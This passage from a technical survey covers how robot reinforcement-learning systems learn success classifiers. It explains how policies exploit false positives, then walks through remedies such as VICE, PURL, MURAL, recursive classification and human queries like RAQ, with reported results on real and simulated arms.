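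The researchers suggest this happened because they mined the hard examples from the training data, which the model already classified almost perfectly, while its remaining difficulties were with images from other locations. The hardest clutter in training therefore differed from the clutter that would cause errors later. Staging a near-miss adds a kind of state that the training data may have lacked altogether, so the sonar result is not direct evidence against staging. It does suggest that the value of a hard negative depends on how well it matches the errors the classifier will make in use, which a person who stages failures in advance has to guess.

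### Failures that nobody thought to stage

The near-misses in *PAKT* are mistakes a person might make with the same part, and anyone who has fitted a memory card could list them. Few people would have listed the odd arm pose that fooled the classifier in Singh's video. It is hard to predict such cases by imagining how the task could go wrong, because the policy responds to whatever raises the score, including poses, shadows and blocked views that have little to do with the task.

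How much this matters depends on how the policy starts. If it starts from demonstrations and a person stands by during training, most early failures are likely to be familiar failed insertions, and a short list of staged examples may cover them. A policy that starts from random actions visits a much wider range of states. Staging therefore best suits the kind of system where people currently use it, and its apparent success there may not carry over to robots that learn with less supervision.

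An incomplete list of near misses is still useful. Suppose that early in training, 4% of rollouts end with a tilted card and 1% with the card resting on the rim of the slot, and the classifier accepts both. Staging tilted cards removes four-fifths of the false rewards, so real successes are more likely to shape the policy. But a card on the rim still earns the full reward, so the 1% can grow during training.

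Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, trained policies on real robots using success classifiers with a precision of up to 95% on recorded data. Precision is the share of accepted images that were true successes. The classifiers nevertheless made many errors once policy training began. The reward was 10 for success and −0.05 for every other step, so one false positive offset the penalty for 200 steps. Zhao and colleagues said that the usual remedies, collecting extra data and writing rules by hand, are laborious and hard to scale.

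Part of the drop in precision between recorded data and live training occurs because successes are rarer, which lowers precision even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. The rest comes from states that were not in the recordings. An operator who notices the robot settling into one of these states can stop, record examples of it and retrain the classifier. HIL-SERL allows for this by collecting extra false positives. But the operator has to watch closely enough to see that a rewarded insertion is a millimetre short, and by then the policy has begun to learn the wrong behaviour. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) updates the classifier during policy training, because a classifier fixed beforehand cannot learn from successes that people confirm later.

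## Can the policy's own attempts serve as negatives without labels?

An operator can record a new near-miss only after noticing that the robot has settled into one, but the training computer already stores the camera images from every rollout. VICE (variational inverse control with events) adds all of these images to the classifier's training set as failures, so nobody has to look at them. This uncovers false positives that no person would have thought to stage. However, it also labels the robot's successes as failures, and several later methods try to limit that damage.

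### The training loop

Fu and colleagues published VICE in 2018. A person provides goal images, and the algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of rollouts.
2. Label every state in those rollouts 0 and every goal image 1.
3. Train the classifier further on the two sets with the cross-entropy loss.
4. Update the policy to earn more reward from the new classifier, then return to step 1.

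In Singh's video, a fixed classifier gave the maximum score to an arm in an odd pose, so the policy could not score higher by leaving that pose. VICE would add images of the pose to the training set as failures in the next round, and their score would drop. The policy would then move towards another high-scoring state, and VICE would add images of that state too.

The classifier in VICE is a discriminator of a particular form:

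D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)].

Here f is the output of a neural network, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. D estimates the probability that a state and action came from the goal examples and not from the policy. The algorithm already knows π, so it only has to learn f. Rearranging the formula gives the reward:

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s).

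The f term is high where the state resembles the goal examples. The other term is high for actions that the policy rarely chooses, which keeps the policy trying varied actions. In theory, once training converges, f is the log probability of the event "task done", so it plays the same role as the log p reward of an ordinary success classifier.

Fu and colleagues derive the practice of labeling every visited state a failure from fitting a probability model to the goal examples. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the model can raise the probability of the goal examples only by lowering it elsewhere. One part of the training gradient therefore raises the model's output on the goal examples, and the other lowers it on samples drawn from the model itself. Drawing such samples directly is hard when the states are images, so a policy trained to reach high-scoring states supplies them. In this derivation,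 the label 0 means only that a state came from the policy, not that the task failed there.

The person also chooses how often the event should happen. The log p reward assumes that it should happen at every step. If it need only happen once, the log-probability of success from step t onwards is

Qₜ = log[ pₜ + (1 − pₜ) exp(Qₜ₊₁) ],

because the event happens either now or, failing that, later. Over two steps with p = 0.5 each, requiring the event both times gives 0.25, and requiring it once gives 0.75. "Once" describes most robot tasks better. It also explains why goal images can replace full demonstrations, since the examples need only show the moment of success. But it makes a stray false positive more valuable to the policy. A single frame with p = 0.99 lifts the whole rollout to at least 0.99, even if every other frame scores near 0.

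### What VICE achieved in simulation

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with an ordinary classifier trained once, on the same goal examples and an equal number of states from a random policy. They also trained a policy on the true success signal, which was 1 inside a goal region and 0 elsewhere. The three tasks were moving a point to a corner of a small maze, making a four-legged "ant" crawl to a target 3 metres away, and pushing a cylinder to a goal with an arm. The table gives the final distance to the goal, averaged over five runs, for the version that rewards success at every step.

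| Task | Goal examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant, from joint angles and coordinates | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher, from images and joint readings | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant ended up almost as far from the target as it began. In the version that rewards success only once, it finished 3.93 metres away, farther than its starting point, while VICE again brought it to within about 0.6 metres. On the pusher, VICE beat the true success signal by a margin well outside the variation between runs. The true signal stays at 0 until the cylinder reaches the goal, while VICE's reward rises as the cylinder gets closer. The difference between VICE and the true signal is less certain on the ant, where results with the true signal varied widely between runs.

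The comparison clearly favours negatives from the current policy over negatives from a random one. A random policy produces mostly easy negatives. The ant, for instance, probably never leaves the area around its starting point, so the fixed classifier has no training examples from the ground between there and the target. Fu and colleagues did not test a classifier trained on staged near-misses, which would have been a much stronger baseline.

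### Making the loop practical on a real robot

The original algorithm learns on-policy, using each batch of rollouts for one update and then discarding it. That takes millions of steps, far too many for a real arm. Singh and colleagues adapted VICE to off-policy learning, which keeps all past experience in a replay buffer and reuses it many times. The discriminator's negatives come from the same buffer. In principle, old states should be weighted to correct for how much the policy has changed since it visited them. Singh and colleagues left these weights out because earlier researchers had found that similar methods work without them.

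The discriminator's formula contains the probability of an action, but a goal image, such as a photograph of a mug on a coaster, has no action attached. Singh and colleagues also modified the method by drawing an action from the current policy for each goal image.

Each final policy had 10 trials on each of the three real-robot tasks where the fixed classifier had failed. Off-policy VICE succeeded in every trial at draping the cloth, in 60% at shelving the book, and in none at pushing the mug onto the coaster. With a few dozen human labels added, VICE succeeded in every trial of all three tasks, so the policy's own states were valuable negatives but not always sufficient.

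SERL, the open-source training package by Luo and colleagues, offers three ways to supply a reward: a hand-written rule, a fixed classifier trained on labelled examples, and VICE. The package made VICE easy to try, but its well-known results do not show how well VICE works because they used the other two options. The circuit-board task used a hand-written reward, while cable routing and moving an object between bins used fixed classifiers. The policy for each task succeeded in 100 of 100 trials.

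### Why the loop finds hard negatives

A simplified discriminator that ignores actions shows what the loop does to each state. Let g be the share of goal images that show a given state, and v the share of visited states that are the same state. If each training batch is half goal images and half visited states, that state contributes

−g log D − v log(1 − D)

to the loss, apart from a constant factor. Setting the derivative to zero gives g/D = v/(1 − D), so the ideal output is

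D = g / (g + v).

The table applies the formula to the mug task. The goal images show the mug in five positions on the coaster, with each position appearing in a fifth of the images.

| State | g | v | Ideal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd arm pose that no one has photographed, before the policy reaches it | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| The same pose, once the policy reaches it in 30% of its states | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
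| Mug in the first position, early in training | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Mug in the first position, once the policy is competent | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Mug in the second position, which the policy seldom uses | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

No training image shows the odd pose until the policy reaches it, so the loss does not constrain the pose's score and the network may output 0.98. After the first visit, the pose appears in training only as a negative, so the ideal output is 0 however small v is.

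The cross-entropy loss gives the most weight to failures that the discriminator scores highly, so nobody needs to pick out the informative images. The policy is also trained to reach states with high scores, so the more it exploits a false positive, the more often that state appears among the negatives. Training the policy in VICE therefore finds the discriminator's mistakes without the separate search that hard negative mining needs in computer vision.

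A real network adjusts more slowly than the formula suggests because its weights change a little at a time, so a false positive keeps producing reward for a while after the policy first visits it. If the network cannot distinguish a fully seated memory card from one that is half a millimetre short, it gives both similar scores. Visits to the near-miss then lower the score of the success as well, and more visits will not separate the two.

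### What the loop costs a competent policy

In the table's fourth row, the policy has learned to put the mug in the first position, and the score for that position has dropped from 0.95 to 0.20. With log D as the reward, each step there now earns −1.61 instead of −0.05. The policy gets less reward because it succeeds at the task reliably.

The policy can raise its reward by moving the mug to the second position, where D is still 0.91. The average of the reward log D − log(1 − D) over the visited states equals the average of log(g/v), which is zero when v equals g everywhere and negative otherwise. The loop therefore trains the policy to visit states in the same proportions as the goal images. That suits copying someone's behaviour, but a person who wants a mug on a coaster usually doesn't care about the proportions, and the policy may keep changing even when it already works.

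The loss looks smaller when all the successful positions are taken together. Every goal image shows a success, so g = 1 and the ideal output is 1/(1 + v), which never drops below 0.5. But it falls below 0.85, the threshold in *PAKT*, once v, the share of visited states that are successes, exceeds about 18%. A system that combines visited-state negatives with a fixed threshold could therefore stop rewarding success as the robot begins to master the task.

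A replay buffer postpones the problem. If 1,000 of its 20,000 states are successes, v is only 0.05 and the pooled output is still 0.95. Keeping the old failures also prevents the discriminator from forgetting past false positives that the policy could otherwise return to.

So far a success still scores higher than a failure, at 0.20 compared with 0. The damage is worse if the network can distinguish the robot's successes from the person's photographs, for example because the light has changed or the robot always leaves the mug's handle pointing to the left. Then none of the goal images match the robot's successes exactly, so g = 0 and the ideal output is 0, the same as for a mug on the floor. Żołna and colleagues observed this mechanism with an expert's gripper in a different shade. The problem gets worse as the robot improves.

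### Treating visited states as unlabelled

A more accurate description of the robot's experience is that nobody knows which states are successes. Xu and Denil (2020), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, build the loss on this description. Their method, PURL, assumes that a share η of the visited states are successes. Write R₁(X) for the average loss on a set of images X when they all have the label 1, and R₀(X) for the average loss when they all have the label 0. With a full set of labels, the quantity to minimise would be

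η R₁(successes) + (1 − η) R₀(failures).

There is no set of known failures, but the visited states are a mixture of successes and failures, so

R₀(visited) = η R₀(successes) + (1 − η) R₀(failures).

Solving for the last term and using the goal examples as the successes gives a loss that needs no labelled failures:

R = η R₁(goal) + max[ −β, R₀(visited) − η R₀(goal) ].

The subtraction cancels the part of the loss that comes from labelling real successes as failures. The remainder should be an average loss on failures, which can't be negative. But a deep network can push the estimate below zero by overfitting the goal examples. The maximum, with a small allowance β, removes the benefit of this overfitting.

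Ignoring the maximum, the ideal output for a single state under this loss is ηg/v instead of g/(g + v). Suppose that 80% of the visited states are successes, spread over the five positions just as in the goal images. For all the successes together, g = 1, v = 0.8 and η = 0.8, so the ordinary discriminator outputs 0.56 and PURL outputs 1, the correct value. But if the policy always uses the first position, then g = 0.2 for that position, and PURL outputs 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.2, the same as VICE. The correction is exact only if the robot's successes are distributed like the examples, which is not the case when a policy always does a task the same way.

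Xu and Denil tested the method in simulation, on a walking figure and on a robot arm that lifted a toy banana or stacked one cube on another. They mostly compared it with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which runs essentially the same loop as VICE but takes positives from whole demonstrations. All the methods did well at walking. On lifting, the PURL version came close to the expert, learned faster than GAIL and reached a higher peak. On stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. PURL's peak performance was clearly better than GAIL's, though it did not match the expert's.

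They also checked the discriminators directly during the lifting task. GAIL's discriminator kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but gradually came to reject other demonstrations by the same expert, so it had memorised those recordings. PURL's discriminator accepted both sets throughout and still rejected known failures. As the policy improved, it also accepted a growing share of the policy's own states, whereas a discriminator that treats all those states as failures is trained to reject them.

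The weak point is η, the assumed share of successes among the policy's attempts. The true share should rise from near 0 towards 1 during training, but Xu and Denil kept η fixed and chose its value by trial. On lifting, 0.5 worked best. A low value made the discriminator reject everything, and a high value made it accept everything. On stacking and lifting, performance eventually levelled off and declined even with PURL. Xu and Denil left adjusting η during training to future research.

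Xu and Denil also used the same loss to stop a policy from exploiting a separately trained reward model. The positives were states with known rewards, and the discriminator judged whether a new state resembled them. If its output was 0.5 or less, the policy received no reward. Without this check, the simulated arm earned high rewards after dropping the banana, because its gripper had moved out of the camera's view. In the stacking task, it blocked the camera's view of the cubes. With the check, the arm received no reward when its gripper left the view, and the lifting policies performed about as well as those trained on the true reward.

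### Smoothing the boundary

Another way to limit the damage is to make it harder for the network to separate two nearly identical images. Mixup, the blending technique that Singh and colleagues used, does this by combining two images sᵢ and sⱼ and their labels yᵢ and yⱼ:

s = λsᵢ + (1 − λ)sⱼ,  y = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

The algorithm draws λ between 0 and 1 from a Beta(α, α) distribution, and a larger α makes even blends more common. A blend of 70% goal image and 30% visited image gets the label 0.7, so the network has to change its output gradually between the two. Spectral normalisation instead divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value. This value is the most the matrix can stretch an input, so after the division no layer can enlarge the difference between two images.

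Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Improving Robots*, combined the two techniques in a system that practised on a real arm for 10 to 30 hours with little supervision. One policy did the task and another undid it, so a person had to reset the scene only about once an hour. The success discriminator took its positives from the last 20 frames of each of 50 demonstrations, and its negatives from the states that the forward policy visited. Sharma and colleagues reasoned that telling the two sets apart is much easier than learning the task, so they also limited the discriminator by updating it only once every 1,000 steps, randomly shifting and cropping its images, and giving it only the wrist camera's view.

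Their reward was −log(1 − D), which equals log(1 + g/v) under the ideal formula. It is 0 for any visited state that is absent from the goal images and positive for every success that matches them. For the mug in the first position, the reward would fall from 3.04 per step early in training to 0.22 once the policy was competent, but it would never become negative.

| Task | Imitation only | After practice |
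|---|---|---|
| Grasping a cube, positions as in the demonstrations | 85% | 100% |
| Grasping a cube, new positions | 8% | 82% |
| Hanging a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
| Covering a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Inserting a soft peg | 4% | 52% |

Each rate comes from 50 trials of the best saved version of the policy. The gains show that visited-state negatives can support long training on a real robot. Sharma and colleagues never tested the method without the smoothing, so it is unclear how much the smoothing contributed. In simulation, policies trained with the learned reward performed nearly as well as those trained with the true reward, but they depended more on the demonstrations, which also guided the policy directly. The researchers suspected that the learned reward was noisier.

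Smoothing limits how fast the discriminator's score can change with the image. This makes the discriminator less likely to reject a success over a trivial difference, but on precise tasks it may also make it accept an insertion that is not quite finished. A memory card half a millimetre short of its seat changes very few pixels, while a shadow across the table changes thousands, so the limit lets the score change less for the near-miss than for the shadow.

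### Keeping unfamiliar states uncertain

A discriminator can also score states too low when the policy has hardly visited them. If it separates the goal images from the early rollouts perfectly, everything between them may score near 0, and the policy gets no signal about which states are closer to the goal. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) replaces the classifier's ordinary output with one based on normalised maximum likelihood. To score a state, it trains one copy of the classifier with that state added as a success and another with it added as a failure. The score is p₁/(p₁ + p₀), where p₁ is the probability of success that the first copy assigns to the state and p₀ is the probability of failure that the second copy assigns to it.

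If the state is unlike anything in the training set, each copy can fit its added label easily, so p₁ and p₀ are both close to 1 and the score is about 0.5. If the training set already contains many similar failures, a single added success changes little, and the score is low. The result is exact for a classifier that treats every state separately. With G goal examples of a state and N visits to it,

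p₁ = (G + 1)/(N + G + 1) and p₀ = (N + 1)/(N + G + 1),

so the score is

(G + 1)/(N + G + 2).

MURAL gives a state that appears in no goal example a score of 0.5 before the first visit, 0.1 after 8 visits and 0.01 after 98. The ideal VICE discriminator would drop to 0 after one visit, and its output before that visit is undefined. MURAL thus rewards the policy for exploring unfamiliar states but reduces the reward with repeated visits, so the policy explores a false positive for a while instead of getting stuck there.

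However, the formula does not help a competent policy. A success state with 20 goal examples and 80 visits scores 21/102, or 0.21, almost exactly what VICE would give it. MURAL solves an exploration problem, but it still gives low rewards to successes that the policy reaches often.

Training two copies to completion for every state would take far too long, so Li and colleagues used meta-learning, which prepares a network to come close to the result of full training after a single small update. They tested MURAL on two mazes, three arm tasks, a walking ant and a robotic hand, all in simulation and mostly with exact coordinates instead of images. MURAL learned faster than VICE and often performed better in the end. In one comparison, VICE got stuck near states that were close to the goal in a straight line but far from it along any usable path, while MURAL found a way round after covering about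 70% of the possible states. Such exploration takes hours on a real arm and sometimes breaks things, and Li and colleagues left real-world tests to later work.

### Learning without a separate success classifier

These methods all learn a reward first and then train a policy on it. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) merged the two stages in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*. Their method, recursive classification of examples, trains a network C(s, a) to predict whether the task will succeed at some later time if the policy takes action a in state s. The ratio C/(1 − C) estimates the probability of that future success, with later successes counting for less.

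A goal example has the label 1. A visited state does not simply have the label 0, because it may lie on the way to success. Its label depends on the network's own prediction for the next state:

label = γw/(1 + γw), where w = C/(1 − C) at the next step.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and the network outputs 0.4 for the next state, which corresponds to a 67% chance of success. The label for the current state is then 0.398. If the next state had no chance of success, the label would be 0. Over many updates, credit for the goal examples spreads backwards through the states that lead to them, much as value estimates do in ordinary reinforcement learning.

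The loss still depends on the balance between examples and visits. It amounts to giving each state a reward proportional to g/v, so a success that the policy reaches frequently still counts for less than a rare one. Eysenbach and colleagues trace this to an unstated assumption in VICE and similar methods that the person who supplied the examples visits each state as often as the robot does. In their illustration, a person tidies objects onto shelves at eye level while the robot mostly works near the floor, so the robot would learn to prefer the high shelves. They also derive a version designed for the worst possible mismatch between the person's visits and the robot's, and suggest that collecting new data during training already provides some of the same protection.

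Eysenbach and colleagues gave each method 200 success examples per task in simulation. Recursive classification outperformed VICE, PURL and several other methods on all seven manipulation tasks with exact state information. It learned to hammer a nail and pick an object out of a bin, where none of the others made any progress. It was also the only method to improve on an image-based task, clearing an object off a table. But they report that the method's probabilities are poorly calibrated even when the policy is good. An engineer therefore can't rely on C to decide when a real robot has finished, and would still need a separate success classifier.

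### What real-robot systems use now

Visited-state negatives are still in use, now with more machinery around them. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, taught real arms from recorded observations of a task, with no rewards and no record of the demonstrator's actions. Their system, MPAIL2, learns a reward r by maximising

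(average r on demonstrations) − (average r on the replay buffer) − β × (gradient penalty).

MPAIL2 trains its reward to be low on everything the robot has done, as off-policy VICE does. A gradient penalty discourages the reward from changing too steeply, as mixup and spectral normalisation did. The positives are whole demonstrations, so the reward measures similarity to the demonstrated behaviour and not just to a finished state. MPAIL2 also learns a world model, a network that predicts an action's results, and uses it to compare plans before the robot moves.

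The table gives average success rates over three training runs. The best version is the saved policy that did best in later tests, and the last version is the one saved at the end of training.

| System | Pushing a block (best / last) | Pick-and-place (best / last) | Mug on a plate (best / last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPAIL2 | 100% / 62% | 82% / 68% | 55% / 35% |
| Without planning | 64% / 34% | 16% / 16% | 4% / 2% |
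| Without planning or a world model | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The version without planning or a world model is close to the basic loop, and it achieved nothing in the time available (under 40 minutes for pick-and-place). Sharma and colleagues had made a similar loop work, but with many hours of practice and with demonstrations that included actions. Han and colleagues argue that planning compensates for a policy that cannot adapt quickly enough to a changing reward.

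MPAIL2 performed worse at the end of training than at its best on all three tasks. Picking the best of several saved versions always makes that version look somewhat better than it is, but a fall from 100% to 62% is hard to explain by selection alone. The fall could happen because a competent policy loses reward for its successes, although other kinds of instability could also cause it. Engineers who use such a reward should save the policy often and test each version against real outcomes, since the learned reward can't be used to identify the best one.

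Other recent systems do not treat unchecked visited states as failures. *PAKT* freezes a classifier trained on hand-labelled images. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a general reward model, VLAC, whose training data include many constructed negatives, such as videos paired with irrelevant instructions. With VLAC as the reward, success on four real tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 rollouts.

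PAKT and MPAIL2 do not use PURL's loss, MURAL's double training or recursive classification. Demonstrations and human corrections now serve much of the purpose that exploration bonuses served in MURAL. The problem that PURL addressed still arises whenever a classifier learns from the robot's own states, but a person can supply the missing labels directly by confirming some of the successes, so EvoHIL treats visited states as negatives only provisionally.

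## Which states should a person label, and what does the labelling cost?

A person can correct only a small share of the labels that VICE gets wrong, so the benefit of human labels depends on which images the person sees. Singh and colleagues chose these images using the classifier's own scores.

### Labelling the highest-scoring state

Singh and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ). It starts from a classifier trained on labelled examples and gives the policy log p as its reward. At fixed intervals, the algorithm searches all the states that the robot has visited since the last query and selects the one with the highest predicted success:

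k = arg maxₜ log p(success | sₜ).

A person says whether that image shows the finished task. The algorithm adds the labelled image to the training set and trains the classifier further, and the policy continues with the updated reward. Researchers set the interval between questions in advance, based on the expected length of the run and the number of questions they want a person to answer.

A more common rule in machine learning is to ask about the example that the classifier is least certain of. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces this rule to a 1994 paper by Lewis and Gale. It applies the rule after each episode, asking people for feedback only on the state-action pairs that the learning agent is least sure about. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a yes-or-no output is

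H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy peaks at 1 bit when p = 0.5 and drops to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. Singh and colleagues found that querying the state with the highest entropy did not work very well, although they give no figures for the comparison. To illustrate the problem with invented scores, suppose the robot in the mug task has reached four kinds of state since the last query.

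| State | p | Entropy in bits | Reward as log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm in an odd pose, mug on the floor | 0.98 | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Mug resting on the rim of the coaster | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.22 |
| Mug half hidden behind the arm | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.69 |
| Mug at the far end of the table | 0.02 | 0.14 | −3.91 |

The entropy rule selects the half-hidden mug. It ranks the odd pose last, tied with the mug at the far end of the table, because the classifier is equally confident about both. RAQ selects the odd pose first because it earns almost the full reward, which makes it the error the policy is most likely to repeat as it trains.

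Singh and colleagues give two reasons for labelling the highest-scoring states. First, false positives have high scores, and the policy is trained to reach high-scoring states, so this is where it exploits the classifier's errors. Second, successes are much rarer than failures in most tasks. A person labelling uncertain states would mostly label ordinary failures, whereas the highest-scoring states include the most likely new successes.

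This rule ignores false negatives. If the classifier gives a properly placed mug a score of 0.40 because of the lighting, the algorithm will not select that state for labelling while any other state in the interval scores higher. This is a reasonable choice because false positives usually do more harm, but it leaves a classifier that rejects too many successes largely uncorrected. The rule also handles only one false positive at a time. If the policy has found two high-scoring poses, the person may not get to label the second until a "no" label has lowered the score of the first.

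Other projects save labels in different ways. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases its queries on the robot's progress. On a cube-picking task, it matched the 100% success rate of a version that queried all the time, with about half as many queries. A version without feedback reached 61%. In *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, a program counted the items that the robot had placed, and an annotator reviewed an episode only when that count differed from the operator's log. The two differed in 422 of 995 episodes, so the annotator could skip more than half. Any episode in which the program and the operator made the same mistake went unreviewed. Unlike RAQ's rule, neither of these is designed to find the states that a policy would exploit.

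### A "no" matters in RAQ but not in VICE-RAQ

Singh and colleagues also combined the queries with their off-policy version of VICE and called the result VICE-RAQ. The two methods select images the same way but use the answers differently.

In RAQ, a person's "no" adds a hard negative to the training set, and a "yes" adds a new goal image. The hard negative has a large effect on the next update because the classifier gave it a high score and its label is now 0.

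VICE-RAQ discards a "no" answer, because VICE already labels every state in the replay buffer as a negative. A "yes" adds the image to the goal examples. Human labels can correct false positives directly in RAQ, but VICE-RAQ relies on the automatic negative labels for this and uses the person's "yes" answers to offset the negative labels wrongly given to real successes.

The formula for the ideal discriminator, D = g/(g + v), gives a rough idea of how much a few answers can help. Suppose 5% of the visited states show the mug with its handle pointing left, as the robot always leaves it, and none of the 80 goal images shows this result. The table shows the effect of adding confirmed images of it to the 80 originals.

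| Confirmed successes added | g | v | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/81 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10/90 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 25 | 25/105 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

Ten answers have a large effect here because there are few goal images. With 10,000 goal images, as in the original VICE experiment on pushing a cylinder, ten more would make almost no difference.

The confirmed images also stay in the replay buffer as negatives, so each appears in training with both labels. The query rule selects the highest-scoring states, so it can miss successes that the network has already learned to separate from the goal images and scores near 0. Queries therefore probably help most when they begin early, while the network still gives similar images similar scores.

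Until the robot first succeeds, the correct answer to every query is "no", and VICE-RAQ does not use these answers. A person could in principle ignore the queries until a success appears, because not answering has the same effect on the data as answering "no".

### What a few dozen answers achieved

The real-robot experiments used a seven-jointed Sawyer arm. The policy received only a camera image of 84 by 84 pixels, with no joint angles or gripper position. For each task, a person supplied 80 goal images before training and then answered queries during it, one every 250 steps for pushing and shelving and one every 500 steps for draping. The success rates come from 10 trials per task and method.

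| | Pushing a mug onto a coaster | Draping a cloth over a box | Shelving a book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal images | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Steps of practice | 6,200 | 25,000 | 19,000 |
| Robot time | about 90 minutes | about 4 hours | about 3 hours |
| Queries | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Success with VICE-RAQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Success with RAQ | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Success with VICE | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Success with a fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |

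The person labelled at most 0.4% of the visited states. Singh and colleagues compare this with an earlier method that asked people which of two rollouts they preferred. That method took about a thousand queries even for simulated tasks without images.

The pushing and bookshelf results show that queries and automatic negatives correct different problems. On pushing, VICE had thousands of automatic negatives and never succeeded, but adding 25 queries raised its success rate to 100%. On the bookshelf, 75 queries without automatic negatives never produced a success. Singh and colleagues credit the combination of the two. Another plausible reason is that a book can go into any of several empty slots and miss each in many ways, which creates more kinds of false positive than 75 answers can remove one by one.

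The exact percentages are uncertain. Six successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%, and ten trials of one trained policy don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

Simulated experiments with five runs per method address that second problem. Singh and colleagues provided only 10 goal images for each of three tasks: pushing a mug, opening a cabinet door by 45 degrees, and lifting a tennis ball to a point 20 centimetres above the table. VICE-RAQ and VICE both solved the pushing task in every run. On the door, VICE-RAQ succeeded nearly every time, while VICE and RAQ each failed in some runs. VICE-RAQ was also far ahead on lifting, and it was the most reliable method both in simulation and on the real arm. VICE alone solved the pushing task in every simulated run but never on the real arm, even with eight times as many goal images.

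Singh and colleagues consider about 50 queries per run a burden worth reducing. They suggest reducing it by better estimating the classifier's uncertainty or by sharing data between tasks.

### One detector for many tasks

RAQ starts from scratch for each new task. *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) describes a system of seven robot arms that shares one success detector among 12 tasks, such as lifting a carrot or placing food in one section of a divided plate. The detector takes the final images of a rollout and the identity of a task, and outputs the probability that the robot has done that task. It uses three cameras because people often could not tell from a single view whether the task was done.

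Each new task begins with about 30 minutes of filming. A person records a clip in which every frame shows success, for example by moving a plate around with an object always on it. The person then records a matching clip of failure, often a near-miss with the object beside the plate, before changing the lighting, background and objects and filming another pair. The person labels a whole clip with one decision, so there are far fewer human judgments than labelled frames. Because the person's hands and the background appear in both clips, the network cannot use them to tell success from failure. A near-miss with a single difference serves the same purpose.

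For some tasks, the researchers could reuse old recordings. A robot practising "lift any object" sometimes lifts a carrot, so a person can look through its rollouts and label the ones where it does as successes for "lift the carrot".

The first detector made mistakes once the robots began to practise, because the robots reached new states and the light and surroundings changed. The researchers labelled images from these rollouts, retrained the detector and repeated the process until it was reliable. They ended with about 5,000 labelled images per task. A program supplied some of the labels by applying known relations between tasks. For example, a successful carrot lift is always a failure at lifting the banana and a success at lifting any object. This gave the detector many examples of wrong-object failures without extra labelling by hand.

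Kalashnikov and colleagues tested the detector on images from a robot whose data they had excluded from training. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Share of successes | False negatives | False positives | False positives on other tasks' outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift any object | 46% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Lift the banana | 8% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Lift the milk | 2% | 7% | 0% | 9% |
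| Place in the top-left section | 12% | 10% | 0% | 8% |

Even these low false-positive rates matter, because successes are rare for most tasks. The banana set contains 510 successes and 5,745 failures. A 2% false-negative rate leaves about 500 accepted successes, and a 1% false-positive rate adds about 57 accepted failures, so roughly one accepted image in ten is wrong. The errors in the last column also affect training, because the system grades each rollout for several related tasks and uses it as data for each. If the detector accepts another object as the milk, the policy for lifting milk receives that rollout as an example of success.

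Kalashnikov and colleagues did not train separate detectors for comparison, so it is unclear how much labelling the shared detector saved. It used about four times as many images per task as HIL-SERL, which typically uses 1,200. But it worked on several robots and with changing objects, in a project that collected nearly 800,000 rollouts over 16 months in three laboratories. A classifier trained in five minutes for one memory card on one bench does not have to handle that much variety.

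### Five images for a new task

Xie and colleagues reduce the labelling for a new task further, to five goal images and no negatives. Data from many earlier tasks supplies the missing information. For arranging pairs of objects, they collected data for 122 tasks, such as putting one object to the left of another, with about 25 positives and 45 negatives for each. The 122 tasks required only 5,490 different images because one image can serve several tasks. For example, an image of a fork to the right of a plate is a success for one arrangement and a failure for another.

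The method trains a network for its ability to learn a new task from a few examples, an approach called meta-learning. Let θ be the network's initial weights and L the cross-entropy loss. For each earlier task, the algorithm takes a few positives and adjusts the weights by one or more gradient steps:

θ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ; positives of this task),

where α is the step size. It then tests the adjusted network θ′ on other examples from the same task, both positive and negative, and changes the starting weights θ to reduce the errors in that test. Repeating this over many tasks yields starting weights from which a short adjustment on positives alone gives a usable classifier.

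Five positives alone could not define a classifier, because a network that accepts everything would fit them perfectly. Negatives from the earlier tasks teach the network what usually distinguishes success from failure. The researchers placed the robot's arm at random in the photographs, so its pose never predicted success and initially has little effect on a classifier for a new arrangement. A staged near-miss also teaches a classifier which features matter, but for a single task.

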